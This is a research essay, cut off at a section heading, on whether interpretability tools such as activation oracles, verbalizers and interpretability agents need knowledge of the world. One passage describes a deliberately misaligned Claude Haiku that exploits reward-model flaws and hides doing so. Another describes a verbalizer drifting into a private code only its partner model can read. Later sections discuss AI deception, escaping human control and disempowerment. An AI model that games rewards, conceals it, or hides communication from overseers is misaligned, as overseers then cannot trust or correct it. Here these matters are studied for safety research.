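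*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced PersonaQA, a test that rules this out. For their own version, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, gave each one attributes such as a favourite food and sport, and trained subject models on 500 short texts about each person. They then gave a subject model only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked an oracle about her favourite food. The oracle had never learned anything about her, and the sentence does not mention food, so it had to find the answer in the activations or guess. For the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for an oracle without training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%.

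These scores are low, but they show that an interpreter can sometimes read out a fact it doesn't know. It did need to know the concepts that make up the fact, since an oracle that had never heard of pizza could hardly have answered "pizza". Similarly, the chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's positions didn't already know the particular idea, but they knew a lot about chess.

### Checking a translation by translating it back

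An activation oracle trains mostly on questions whose answers people can work out from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way for Anthropic to do without such answers. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Both start as copies of the subject model. The score is

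share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

with both errors measured as squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the description has captured 70% of the variation.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the original texts, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could accurately turn back into activations. For three Claude models, the score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

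A description can score well without being true, so the researchers checked some descriptions against the subject's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although Opus had not yet written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Opus's own activations, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", though some lines were garbled.

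The verbalizer also produces false claims. When given an activation from a text on Korean history, its output included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of royal records. False claims are usually close to the subject of the text, and claims about its general theme are more reliable than claims about details. World knowledge probably contributes to both the false details and the more reliable themes. A verbalizer without knowledge of Korean history could not have named the wrong records, but it would also have had trouble identifying the text's subject.

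Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included fake documents about an Oxford study of the flaws in reward models (which score a model's answers during training), and it had learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with a verbalizer found the root cause of the misalignment without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably managed.

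The result is impressive, but the verbalizer was a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and think their training drew it out. One could test how much that knowledge helped by giving the agents a verbalizer made from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks in terms of their parts and how they interact. That has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this translation, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line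 of defence.

Lindsey's other reasons concern urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models have misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

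It is less clear how much such tools help an investigator. Karvonen and colleagues gave an auditing agent an oracle in place of an earlier tool that also reads activations. The agent had to work out what bad advice a model had learned to give, and it averaged about 2 out of 5 with either tool. The oracle was easier to use, since the earlier tool needed tuning over roughly 100 runs. Anthropic's verbalizers helped agents find the cause of Haiku's misalignment, but agents with them did not find significantly more of the odd behaviours that resulted. The verbalizers also helped agents that could search all of the model's training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining documents, where a search usually turned up the fake study almost at once.

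An oracle or verbalizer describes what an activation contains, but gives almost no account of how the network computed it or which algorithm the network is running. Supplying these semantic labels is roughly the half of the work that an ignorant interpreter would have to leave to someone else. If Anthropic is right that this is the tractable half, an ignorant interpreter is less likely to be useful soon.

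### Does a model explain itself best?

People often suppose that a model has some special insight into its own workings. Barez and colleagues list this "privileged access hypothesis" among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. The most detailed test is in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues. They trained several models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's sparse autoencoder features, using existing labels as the right answers. Then they tested the models on new features, on whole activations, and on the difference between the activations for two similar sentences.

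A model whose activations have a different length from Llama's can't take them in directly, so Li and colleagues gave such models a projection, a grid of numbers that converts one length to the other. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, they tried two projections. They started one with random numbers and first trained the other on ordinary text to turn the small model's activations into close approximations of the large model's. They then trained each projection along with the interpreter.

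| Interpreter | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | 76.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The first column is a language model's rating of how well each description matches the existing label. The other two measure how well the descriptions predict real activations, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B did best on all three.

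It also learned from far fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower.

### Shared knowledge or shared format

A copy of the subject might have an advantage as an interpreter because it has the same knowledge and uses the same internal format, so a given direction in its activations means much the same thing as in the subject's. The difference matters for separation because an interpreter can't share the subject's knowledge and remain ignorant, but a developer might be able to give it the format alone.

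The two versions of Llama-3.1-70B come close to separating these explanations. They start with identical knowledge, and presumably know more about the world than the 8B model does. They differ only in their starting projection, and the version with the pre-trained projection closes 84% of the gap to the 8B model on new features, 56% on whole activations and 39% on differences. A shared format therefore accounts for a large part of the advantage. The rest could come from knowledge or from differences in format that a simple projection can't remove.

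*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its interpreter reads activations from several unrelated models, using a separate adapter for each to convert them into a form it can take in as words. In one experiment, the researchers froze a Qwen3-4B interpreter that had learned to answer questions about Llama's activations, then trained only a new adapter for a different subject, Qwen3-4B itself. It scored 0.260 for overlap with the right answers, against 0.254 for an interpreter trained for that subject throughout, so the skill of answering questions about activations had carried over and only the conversion had to be learned again. On the same test, an activation oracle scored 0.198 and LatentQA 0.235, although the *Doc2LoRA* researchers could not reproduce LatentQA from its released code.

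However, format cannot explain all of the copy's advantage. Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as "Hint: A", and trained interpreters to predict how its answer would change without the hint. A copy of Qwen predicted the exact outcome 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The interpreters worked from the text of the question, so they had no activations to convert. The copy may have done better because it would tend to choose the same answers as the subject, including wrong ones. That is a kind of shared knowledge, but it consists of one model's habits and mistakes, and an interpreter would not gain it by knowing more about the world.

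An interpreter without this knowledge could get it by running the subject twice, with and without the hint. Running the experiment also works for activation patching. The copy predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%, but a program that carries out the patch gets it right every time and needs no knowledge of what the words mean.

Researchers disagree about whether self-knowledge helps a model explain or predict its own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same evidence about each other's behaviour as about their own, and found that a model had no advantage when the behaviour was its own. The two results may be compatible,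 because the outside models in the first study saw only the subject's inputs and outputs, while those in the second trained on many facts about how it behaves. If such training can make up for the difference, an interpreter does not need to be built from the model it interprets, but an outside one needs more evidence about that model.

None of these experiments varied the interpreter's knowledge of the world while keeping its format fixed. The biology comparison suggested earlier for explainers would do this if both interpreters were copies of the model they interpret and one had its knowledge of biology removed. Removing that knowledge might also disturb the format, so the experimenters would need to check that the two copies still represent topics other than biology in the same way.

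### What smaller and simpler interpreters can do

An interpreter can be smaller than the model it interprets. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes interpreters with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, although larger ones generally did better. When Qwen3-4B read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, it matched a copy of Llama at classifying texts (0.289 against 0.286) and summarizing them (0.270 against 0.264), but was worse at retrieving specific facts (0.265 against 0.295). Retrieving facts may require more knowledge from the interpreter, which would explain the gap. But Qwen also comes from a different family of models, and the scores vary a lot from one question to the next.

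Even a general model with only 0.6 billion parameters has learned a lot about food, films and history from its training text, so shrinking the interpreter is a poor way to test whether it needs world knowledge.

The last row of Li and colleagues' table, for the nearest-neighbour lookup, is more informative. The lookup finds the training-set feature most similar to a new activation and copies its label. On whole activations it scored 38.9, well above Qwen3-8B and even above the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the pre-trained projection. So with a large enough table of labelled features, a program with no knowledge of what the labels mean can beat a knowledgeable interpreter that doesn't share the subject's format.

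But somebody with world knowledge had to write the lookup table, and it covers only concepts that already have labels. It also can't combine two labels into a new description, which a language model does easily. When explaining itself, Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the lookup table with about a hundredth as many examples.

In some early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the training on summaries and accidentally got a verbalizer whose descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. The text carried more and more information about the activations, but only the reconstructor could use it. An interpreter with no knowledge of the world might be able to learn a private code like this, since it would be scored only on how accurate the reconstruction is. No one has shown that it can, because these verbalizers also began as copies of the subject.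 Even if it did, someone who knows the world would still have to work out what the code refers to.

An interpreter can also fail to name something for reasons other than ignorance. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, and counts words closely associated with the right one separately from exact answers. A test of an ignorant interpreter would need both distinctions. If the interpreter answered "flat round food" instead of "pizza", it would have read the activation fairly well, but an exact-match score would count the answer as a failure.

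## What AI agents draw on when they do interpretability research

Someone has to decide what to ask an activation oracle, whereas an interpretability agent can choose its own questions. The agent is a language model that researchers give tools and access to the subject model so that it can run its own experiments. An early example was MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues published in 2024. In most earlier work, including GPT-4's labelling of GPT-2's neurons, people chose the experiments and the language model only analysed the results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, credit MAIA with showing that an agent can design experiments itself and use the results to refine its hypotheses.

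### Two runs, step by step

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that explains a circuit one component at a time. People tell it where the circuit is and give it a few of the model's inputs and outputs. One of its subject models is a tiny transformer that reports what fraction of the letters so far were "x". Given c, x, a, it answers 0, 1/2, 1/3. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE studied the first MLP layer as follows:

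1. It wrote code to record the layer's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 away from each other.
2. It proposed that the layer detects whether a letter is "x".
3. It wrote more code to replace the layer's output for "x" with its output for another letter, and the reverse. The model then behaved almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed (effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is a complete switch).
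4. It accepted the hypothesis. If the test had failed, HyVE would have gone back to step 2 with a note of what it had ruled out, and it could try up to three hypotheses.
5. After studying the circuit's other component, it concluded that the model computes a running fraction of "x".

This required knowing Python and a software library for inspecting the internals of transformers, and understanding that a swap can test a causal claim. Knowledge of the world wasn't needed, because "x" could have been any symbol.

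Haklay and colleagues describe a run where the agent used much more of what it knew. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied an attention head in GPT-2 that helps complete sentences about two people. If John gives something away in a sentence about Mary and John, for example, the next word should be "Mary". The agent saw that the head attends to the person who isn't giving anything. It then wrote its own sentences to test when this happens, replacing giving with talking or listening, and people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and does not work for companies or celestial bodies.

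An agent that couldn't tell a person from a company would not have thought of that test. It might have found the same boundary by trying thousands of random words, but it would have ended up with two lists of words and no explanation of the difference. The actual agent's knowledge of people also led it to add an untested explanation, that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social life follows predictable patterns.

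### Getting the answer without the research

The problem with that second run is that Claude Opus 4.1 already knew the published answer, since the circuit is one of the most famous in the field. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described what they do. It correctly described the head in this run as one that copies the right name to the end of the sentence. GPT-5, which judged the agent's explanations, also remembered some of the circuit.

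Memorisation is easy to miss. Claude did not mention during the run that it recognised the task, it mostly used different terms from the original paper, and its explanations were not perfect. On another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but then guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one from a single example sentence.

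To find out whether the experiments mattered at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply. An agent that was only reciting from memory would do equally well at any α, so this one was using the evidence. The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because the agent may have relied on memory there or recovered the pattern despite the noise.

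The main comparison covered six circuits that people had already explained. The agent's explanations were competitive with the human ones but did not consistently match them. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component, but did only about as well as a simpler system in which Claude read one fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues suspect the scoring is at fault, because it covers only the final answers and not how carefully the agent tested them. The result is also mildly encouraging for a narrow interpreter, since the simpler system did not have to choose any experiments.

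The human explanations were not always right either. Researchers had described one head in another model as attending to the previous word, but over 150 ordinary texts the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a score that doesn't depend on human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. The score uses this to measure, from −1 to 1, how well the agent grouped similar heads together. Across the five circuits tested, the groups in the published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored −0.18 or less. A developer could use this score to train or test an interpreter that knows nothing about people, without the risk that it had read the answers in a paper.

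Khan and colleagues avoided published answers in a different way. Their test has 84 small circuits with 163 components, derived from programs compiled with Tracr and retrained so that their weights look more natural. They tried four language models in HyVE:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component put in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
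| Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The last row comes from human ratings of 17 components. The first row involves five categories, three for MLP layers and two for attention heads. It is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always chose the most common category for each type of component would be right 64% of the time, nearly as often as Qwen. The descriptions are harder to get right by luck.

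An agent can also guess a whole task from the example inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model as HyVE but not its fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified the tasks as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but it tested a causal claim in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network it was meant to explain.

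### Which failures come from which gaps

The agents in these studies drew on at least five kinds of knowledge and skill: coding, statistics, the interpretability literature, what the inputs mean, and research judgement. Their failures came mostly from mistakes in coding, interpreting measurements and judgement.

Many of the models' coding errors were basic, such as mixing up array dimensions, calling library functions incorrectly, or not accounting for the invisible token that the library adds to the start of each text. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests of the four models, but nearly half of its code failed, so many of those tests produced nothing useful. Newer models presumably make fewer of these mistakes, and Khan and colleagues think better tools would prevent many of them.

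Judgement was the other main weakness in HyVE. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often planned tests that checked only part of the hypothesis. For example, one agent studied a model that flags words like "offer" and "free" as spam. The agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, then planned a test that didn't check the part about earlier words. Gemini also showed poor judgement when Khan and colleagues moved from small circuits to one in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. It had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, but got seven of the ten components in this one wrong. It often saw that a component's activity was correlated with the right answer and assumed that the component helped produce it. Claude got eight right and two partly right.

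*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent agents on a different job. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and had to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2. The agent wrote texts, saw which features they activated, and submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues then compared it with a reference feature that people had chosen. The best agents' features were nearly as good as the reference features at responding to the concept and not to similar texts (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100), but much worse at changing what Gemma writes. When Tan and colleagues turned up the reference features, a judge rated Gemma's answers about 2.3 points out of 4 closer to the concept than in the control runs. For the best agent's features, the gain was about 1.3 points.

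In some of the mistakes, the agent failed to act on its own measurements. Claude Opus 5, looking for a Portuguese feature, wrote a sensible set of matching sentences in three languages, but then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature about clinical symptoms, found one that activated strongly on a patient's history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed the activation as negligible. When asked to introduce itself with that feature turned up, Gemma claimed to be a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure.

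Both models know what English is and what a symptom is, so ignorance of the subject did not cause these failures. In a third case, knowledge of the subject clearly helped. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded to sentences about cats and suspected that it responded only to the letters "cat". The model tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", got strong activations from both, and rejected the feature. An interpreter that had never heard of cats could also have tested for the letters, but someone would have had to tell it which texts were about the animal.

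| What the agent draws on | What it is for | Failures in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Recording and swapping activations | Many experiments never ran |
| Statistics | Comparing activations on different texts | Agents chose features that their own numbers counted against |
| Interpretability literature | Knowing which methods exist and what their results mean | Memorised answers made one agent's skill hard to judge |
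| Knowledge of what the inputs mean | Writing good test texts and naming results | None that clearly came from lacking it |
| Research judgement | Choosing a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong | Tests covered half a claim, or agents skipped them |

The fourth row describes a limit of the evidence. Every agent was a general language model that already knew about cats, companies and Portuguese, so these tests could show little about how an agent without such knowledge would perform. They do show that this knowledge is not enough for good research.

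The literature may be the easiest of the five to supply separately. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent instructions that explain each tool and how to read its results. An agent needs to know such methods but need not have read what other researchers found in a particular circuit.

### Does research take general ability?

Research judgement seems harder to supply as a set of instructions. A good researcher notices that a result is odd, thinks of an explanation from some other field and knows when to give up. If the same abilities make someone good at business or politics, an AI that is excellent at interpretability research will be capable of much else, even if it knows few facts.

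Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a related argument about alignment as a whole in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its chapter *An Alchemy, Not a Science* discusses both interpretability and the hope that AI will solve alignment. A critical review, *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, quotes the main passages. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that solving alignment would require understanding much more about intelligence and how to build it. They say an AI that could do this would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive", and people would struggle to tell its correct solutions from its traps.

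But they make an exception for interpretability, agreeing that "a relatively unintelligent AI could help" with it, which is part of what a narrow interpreter would require. They object that reading an AI's mind is not a plan for aligning it, just as knowing what happens inside atoms is not a plan for a safe reactor. *The Problem*, a MIRI statement, similarly predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mixture of skills, some above the human level and some below it. These views don't settle whether a relatively unintelligent AI could do interpretability research as well as an expert, since helping with research is a much lower standard.

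The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about using AI for this work. Carlsmith's main concern is whether people can tell good research from bad. In experimental work, people can test a claim's predictions, as in biology or physics. In conceptual work, such as developing an overall safety strategy, they mostly have to rely on thinking and arguing, and often still disagree. Carlsmith counts interpretability as experimental and expects it to be among the easier kinds of alignment research to automate. Better interpretability could then help people decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual work.

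Easy checking also helps a narrow interpreter, since its training can rely on experiments instead of human approval. But Carlsmith also points out that this work takes creativity, research taste and a sense of which experiment to run next. His goal in the essay is an AI that can do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He does not try to work out how much an AI would need to know to do only interpretability.

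Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would be capable of expert alignment research. This leaves open whether some AI could do such research without being able to escape, and the case for a narrow interpreter depends on that being possible. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can improve safety a great deal but cannot yet disempower humanity, and suggests widening it with countermeasures that limit what AI systems can do. A narrow interpreter would also widen it if it were as useful as a general model and less dangerous.

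The review of Yudkowsky and Soares proposes AI systems that are far better than people at weighing large amounts of evidence, no better at other kinds of thinking, and weak at steering events. These systems would predict which approaches to safety will work. They would be narrow in ability but would need broad knowledge to judge the evidence. The reviewer thinks the biggest obstacle to building an AI that accepts correction is that nobody can observe how willing it is to be corrected. If so, better instruments would matter more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. One commenter replied that even someone who could measure this willingness perfectly could not build such an AI within a year, and would probably need five years and at least one more major insight.

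A more modest reply to the argument from general ability is that an interpreter need not do all of the research. People could choose the question and decide what would count as an answer, leaving the interpreter to do the measuring. Some of the evidence above supports this. The system that read a fixed batch of results did as well as Haklay and colleagues' agent. HyVE had a Claude model follow a fixed sequence of steps, including a causal test for each component. The same model working freely often skipped that test, and its component descriptions were worse. In both cases, a procedure that people had written replaced some of the agent's judgement.

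Human direction keeps people in the process, but the work was automated because there is too much of it for people to do. People had also located all of these circuits in advance. The directed systems were still general language models, and they had to generate their own explanations. So nobody has yet shown that a narrow tool can do this part of the work well under human direction. There is also no experiment in which a narrow interpreter failed because it lacked general ability.

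### Can interpretability skill rise on its own?

If interpretability research depends on general ability, models that are better at most things should also be better at this. Tan and colleagues checked this on a small scale by comparing the scores of four of their agents with an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. The rank correlation was 0.8, where 1 means the same order, but four models in random order would agree at least that well one time in six. For finding features that change what Gemma writes, the correlation was only 0.4. The comparison did not include Kimi K3, which had the highest overall score of the ten agents.

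In Khan and colleagues' results, Claude and Gemini each led on two measures and GPT-5.4 led on one, which does not suggest a single scale of ability. But four models are too few to be sure, and a model that writes faulty code can score badly for reasons that have little to do with interpretability.

A correlation would not settle the matter anyway, because developers usually improve many skills at once. To learn whether this one can rise alone, someone has to try to raise it. That has worked for parts of the job. The 8-billion-parameter explainer that Puri and colleagues describe beat GPT-4o mini at the labelling task it had trained for. None of the three studies of agents trained a model to do the research itself and then measured what else had changed. An experiment could go like this:

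1. Give twenty or more models the same interpretability tasks and a set of general tests, with ready-made tools so that coding errors matter less.
2. Fit a line, *T* = *a* + *bG*, where *T* is the interpretability score and *G* the general score. The slope *b* shows how steeply the two rise together, and the distances from the line show how much they vary separately.
3. Make two copies of one model. Train one on interpretability research and the other, for the same amount of time, on ordinary programming.
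4. Test both copies and the original on new kinds of network, and repeat the general tests.

Suppose the original scores 50 on interpretability and 60 on the general tests. If the copy trained on interpretability scores 70 and 60, and the copy trained on programming scores 55 and 62, then interpretability training has raised the interpretability score by 15 points more than programming did, without any general improvement. If the first copy improved only on networks like those it trained on, its new skill would be closer to that of the Tracr decompilers than to research.

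The general tests should cover planning and persuasion as well as science and mathematics, because people worry most about those abilities. They should also measure factual knowledge separately, because the first copy would retain everything the original had learned about people and places. The experiment could therefore separate interpretability skill from other abilities but not from other knowledge.

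## Training a narrow interpreter from scratch

A copy of a general model keeps its knowledge of people and places however long it trains on interpretability. A developer who wants an interpreter without that knowledge could instead start from random weights and train only on, say, mathematics, code and neural networks with known workings. It is unclear whether a model trained so narrowly could become an expert.

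*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that the best systems in any one field are currently general ones. For example, the models that write the best code also know about Roman history and home cooking. Developers may just find general models convenient to build, or some narrow skills may be very hard to learn from narrow data. Michaud and colleagues constructed a task that is very hard to learn from narrow data.

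### A skill that needs simpler skills first

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. In compositional multitask sparse parity, the input consists of control bits and task bits. Each control bit switches on one subtask, and each subtask has its own fixed set of task bits. The network has to output the parity of all the task bits that belong to the active subtasks. It has to learn which bits those are from examples alone.

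Suppose there are four task bits, and that subtask A uses the first and third while subtask B uses the second and fourth. If the task bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the right answers are:

| Active subtasks | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. Its answer is also the parity of the two answers above it.

In the main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples.

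Parity is hard to learn because a network gains no accuracy until it has found every relevant bit. With 15 of the 16 bits, it still does no better than chance, because the last bit can flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that also sees the simple subtasks can learn each four-bit parity separately and then take the parity of the four results.

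Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, and more succeeded (27 of 40, compared with 19). But even networks with one hidden layer trained on the mixture did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the mixture must also help in some other way.

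They caution that the task is "fairly contrived" and that the effect may be much weaker for real skills. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to train on a broad collection of text. For most skills, partial progress also improves performance. An interpreter that understands half of a circuit can usually make some correct predictions about it.

The broad training in this experiment consisted of four easier parity problems, with no facts about the world. The experiment therefore supports teaching an interpreter the component skills of reading networks, but it doesn't show that those skills include anything found only on the web.

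### Mathematics and code without the web

Developers normally pretrain a language model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on examples of the tasks they want it to do. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped pretraining. Starting from random weights, they trained some models only on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with worked answers, and others only on about 2.6 million programming questions.

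A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. A programming model with 14 billion parameters scored 51% on one version of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Otherwise identical models that were first trained on 18 trillion tokens of general data scored 8 to 20 points higher. Less than 0.1% of the usual pretraining was enough to close up to 84% of the remaining gap.

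This is the best evidence that a narrow interpreter could become highly skilled, because few people would have expected such scores without pretraining. The people who assembled the training questions also removed any that closely resembled the test questions, so the models were not just repeating answers. But the models did have some knowledge of the world, because their data included explanations in English. Hassid and colleagues note that developers often collect such answers from other models, which have usually been trained on web text.

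Hassid and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly fits a model to the type of problem it will be tested on. An interpreter trained the same way might be excellent on networks like those in its training set and poor on others.

Skill at mathematics also transfers badly to fields that depend on facts. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after both had trained on the same medical questions. The version that had first trained on worked reasoning, mainly about mathematics and code, averaged 38.1% on medical tests, while the other averaged 52.8%. The earlier training may have interfered with learning medicine. An interpreter trained on mathematics could have the same problem when labelling features, which requires factual knowledge, but it should have less trouble with structural accounts.

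### Which general text helps

A developer might accept some general text in the training data if it helped enough. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, investigated which datasets are useful for small reasoning models. They trained one model on all of their datasets and others with one dataset left out, then measured each model's loss on sample texts about code, mathematics and general knowledge:

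effect of a dataset = loss without it − loss with it

A positive number means the dataset helped. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hurt performance the most in all three areas. Leaving out Wikipedia made little difference to mathematics or code. StarCoder, a collection of programs, helped with mathematics as well as code.

Wikipedia contains many facts, so its small effect suggests that facts about the world contribute little to mathematics or programming. Something else in the educational pages must have helped, perhaps their explanations or their variety. But the test probably favoured those pages, because Zhao, Chang and colleagues chose the sample texts partly with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates how educational a text is. They also measured how well the models predicted every word, and a model can predict a mathematics text better just by knowing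 more English.

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a 10-trillion-token collection and separated bare programs from texts that mix code with explanation. Including bare programs, which took up space that other data could have filled, improved programming but lowered scores on mathematics tests by about 14%. They think much of the benefit that others had credited to code comes from texts that combine code or mathematics with explanations in words. Their result for code differs from StarCoder's, possibly because they removed comments from their programs and measured test scores instead of loss.

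If they are right, a narrow interpreter would need worked explanations of networks as well as the networks. It may also need them early. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four models on a trillion tokens each. Worked reasoning made up a fifth of the data for three of them. After later training, those three still led the fourth by an average of 19%, and the fourth did not catch up even with extra fine-tuning. The variety of the reasoning examples mattered most during pretraining, and their quality mattered most during fine-tuning. All four models also read general text, so the experiment doesn't test whether they needed it.

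### Practice without subject matter

Some useful training data contain no facts about the world. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used simple programs to generate balanced brackets, lists to sort or reverse, and records of items added to and removed from a stack. They trained models on these before training them on ordinary data.

In one test, a very small transformer is given 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one symbol. Models trained with the bracket exercises were right 98% of the time, compared with 10% for models trained without them. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to look back for the one that is still open, which may be good practice for looking up a pair. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the training sequences, so it depended on the structure of those sequences.

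Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, improved when procedural data made up as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of their training. They could reach the same loss with 55% of the usual language data, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. Jiang and colleagues reset the models' representations of individual tokens between the two stages, so the benefit can't have come from knowing particular symbols. But the models still learned language, code and mathematics from ordinary data, and the procedural data only reduced how much of it they needed.

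Learning language can help with abstract tasks too. *Nothing from Something* (2026) reports that small models learned new mathematical concepts faster if they were first trained on language. To learn zero, they may have used a concept such as "nothing", though the experiments didn't test this.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied how to divide training between single facts and chains of reasoning. They invented a world of 64 entities and 8 relations. A fact might be that relation 3 leads from entity 12 to entity 40, and a chain follows several relations in turn. They left some facts out of the training chains and tested whether a model could still use them in chains. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone, and longer chains generally needed a larger share of single facts.

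Practising the parts as well as the whole helped, as it did in the parity experiment. An interpreter might practise analysing single mechanisms, such as a copying head, and also complete networks.

### How much remembered facts help

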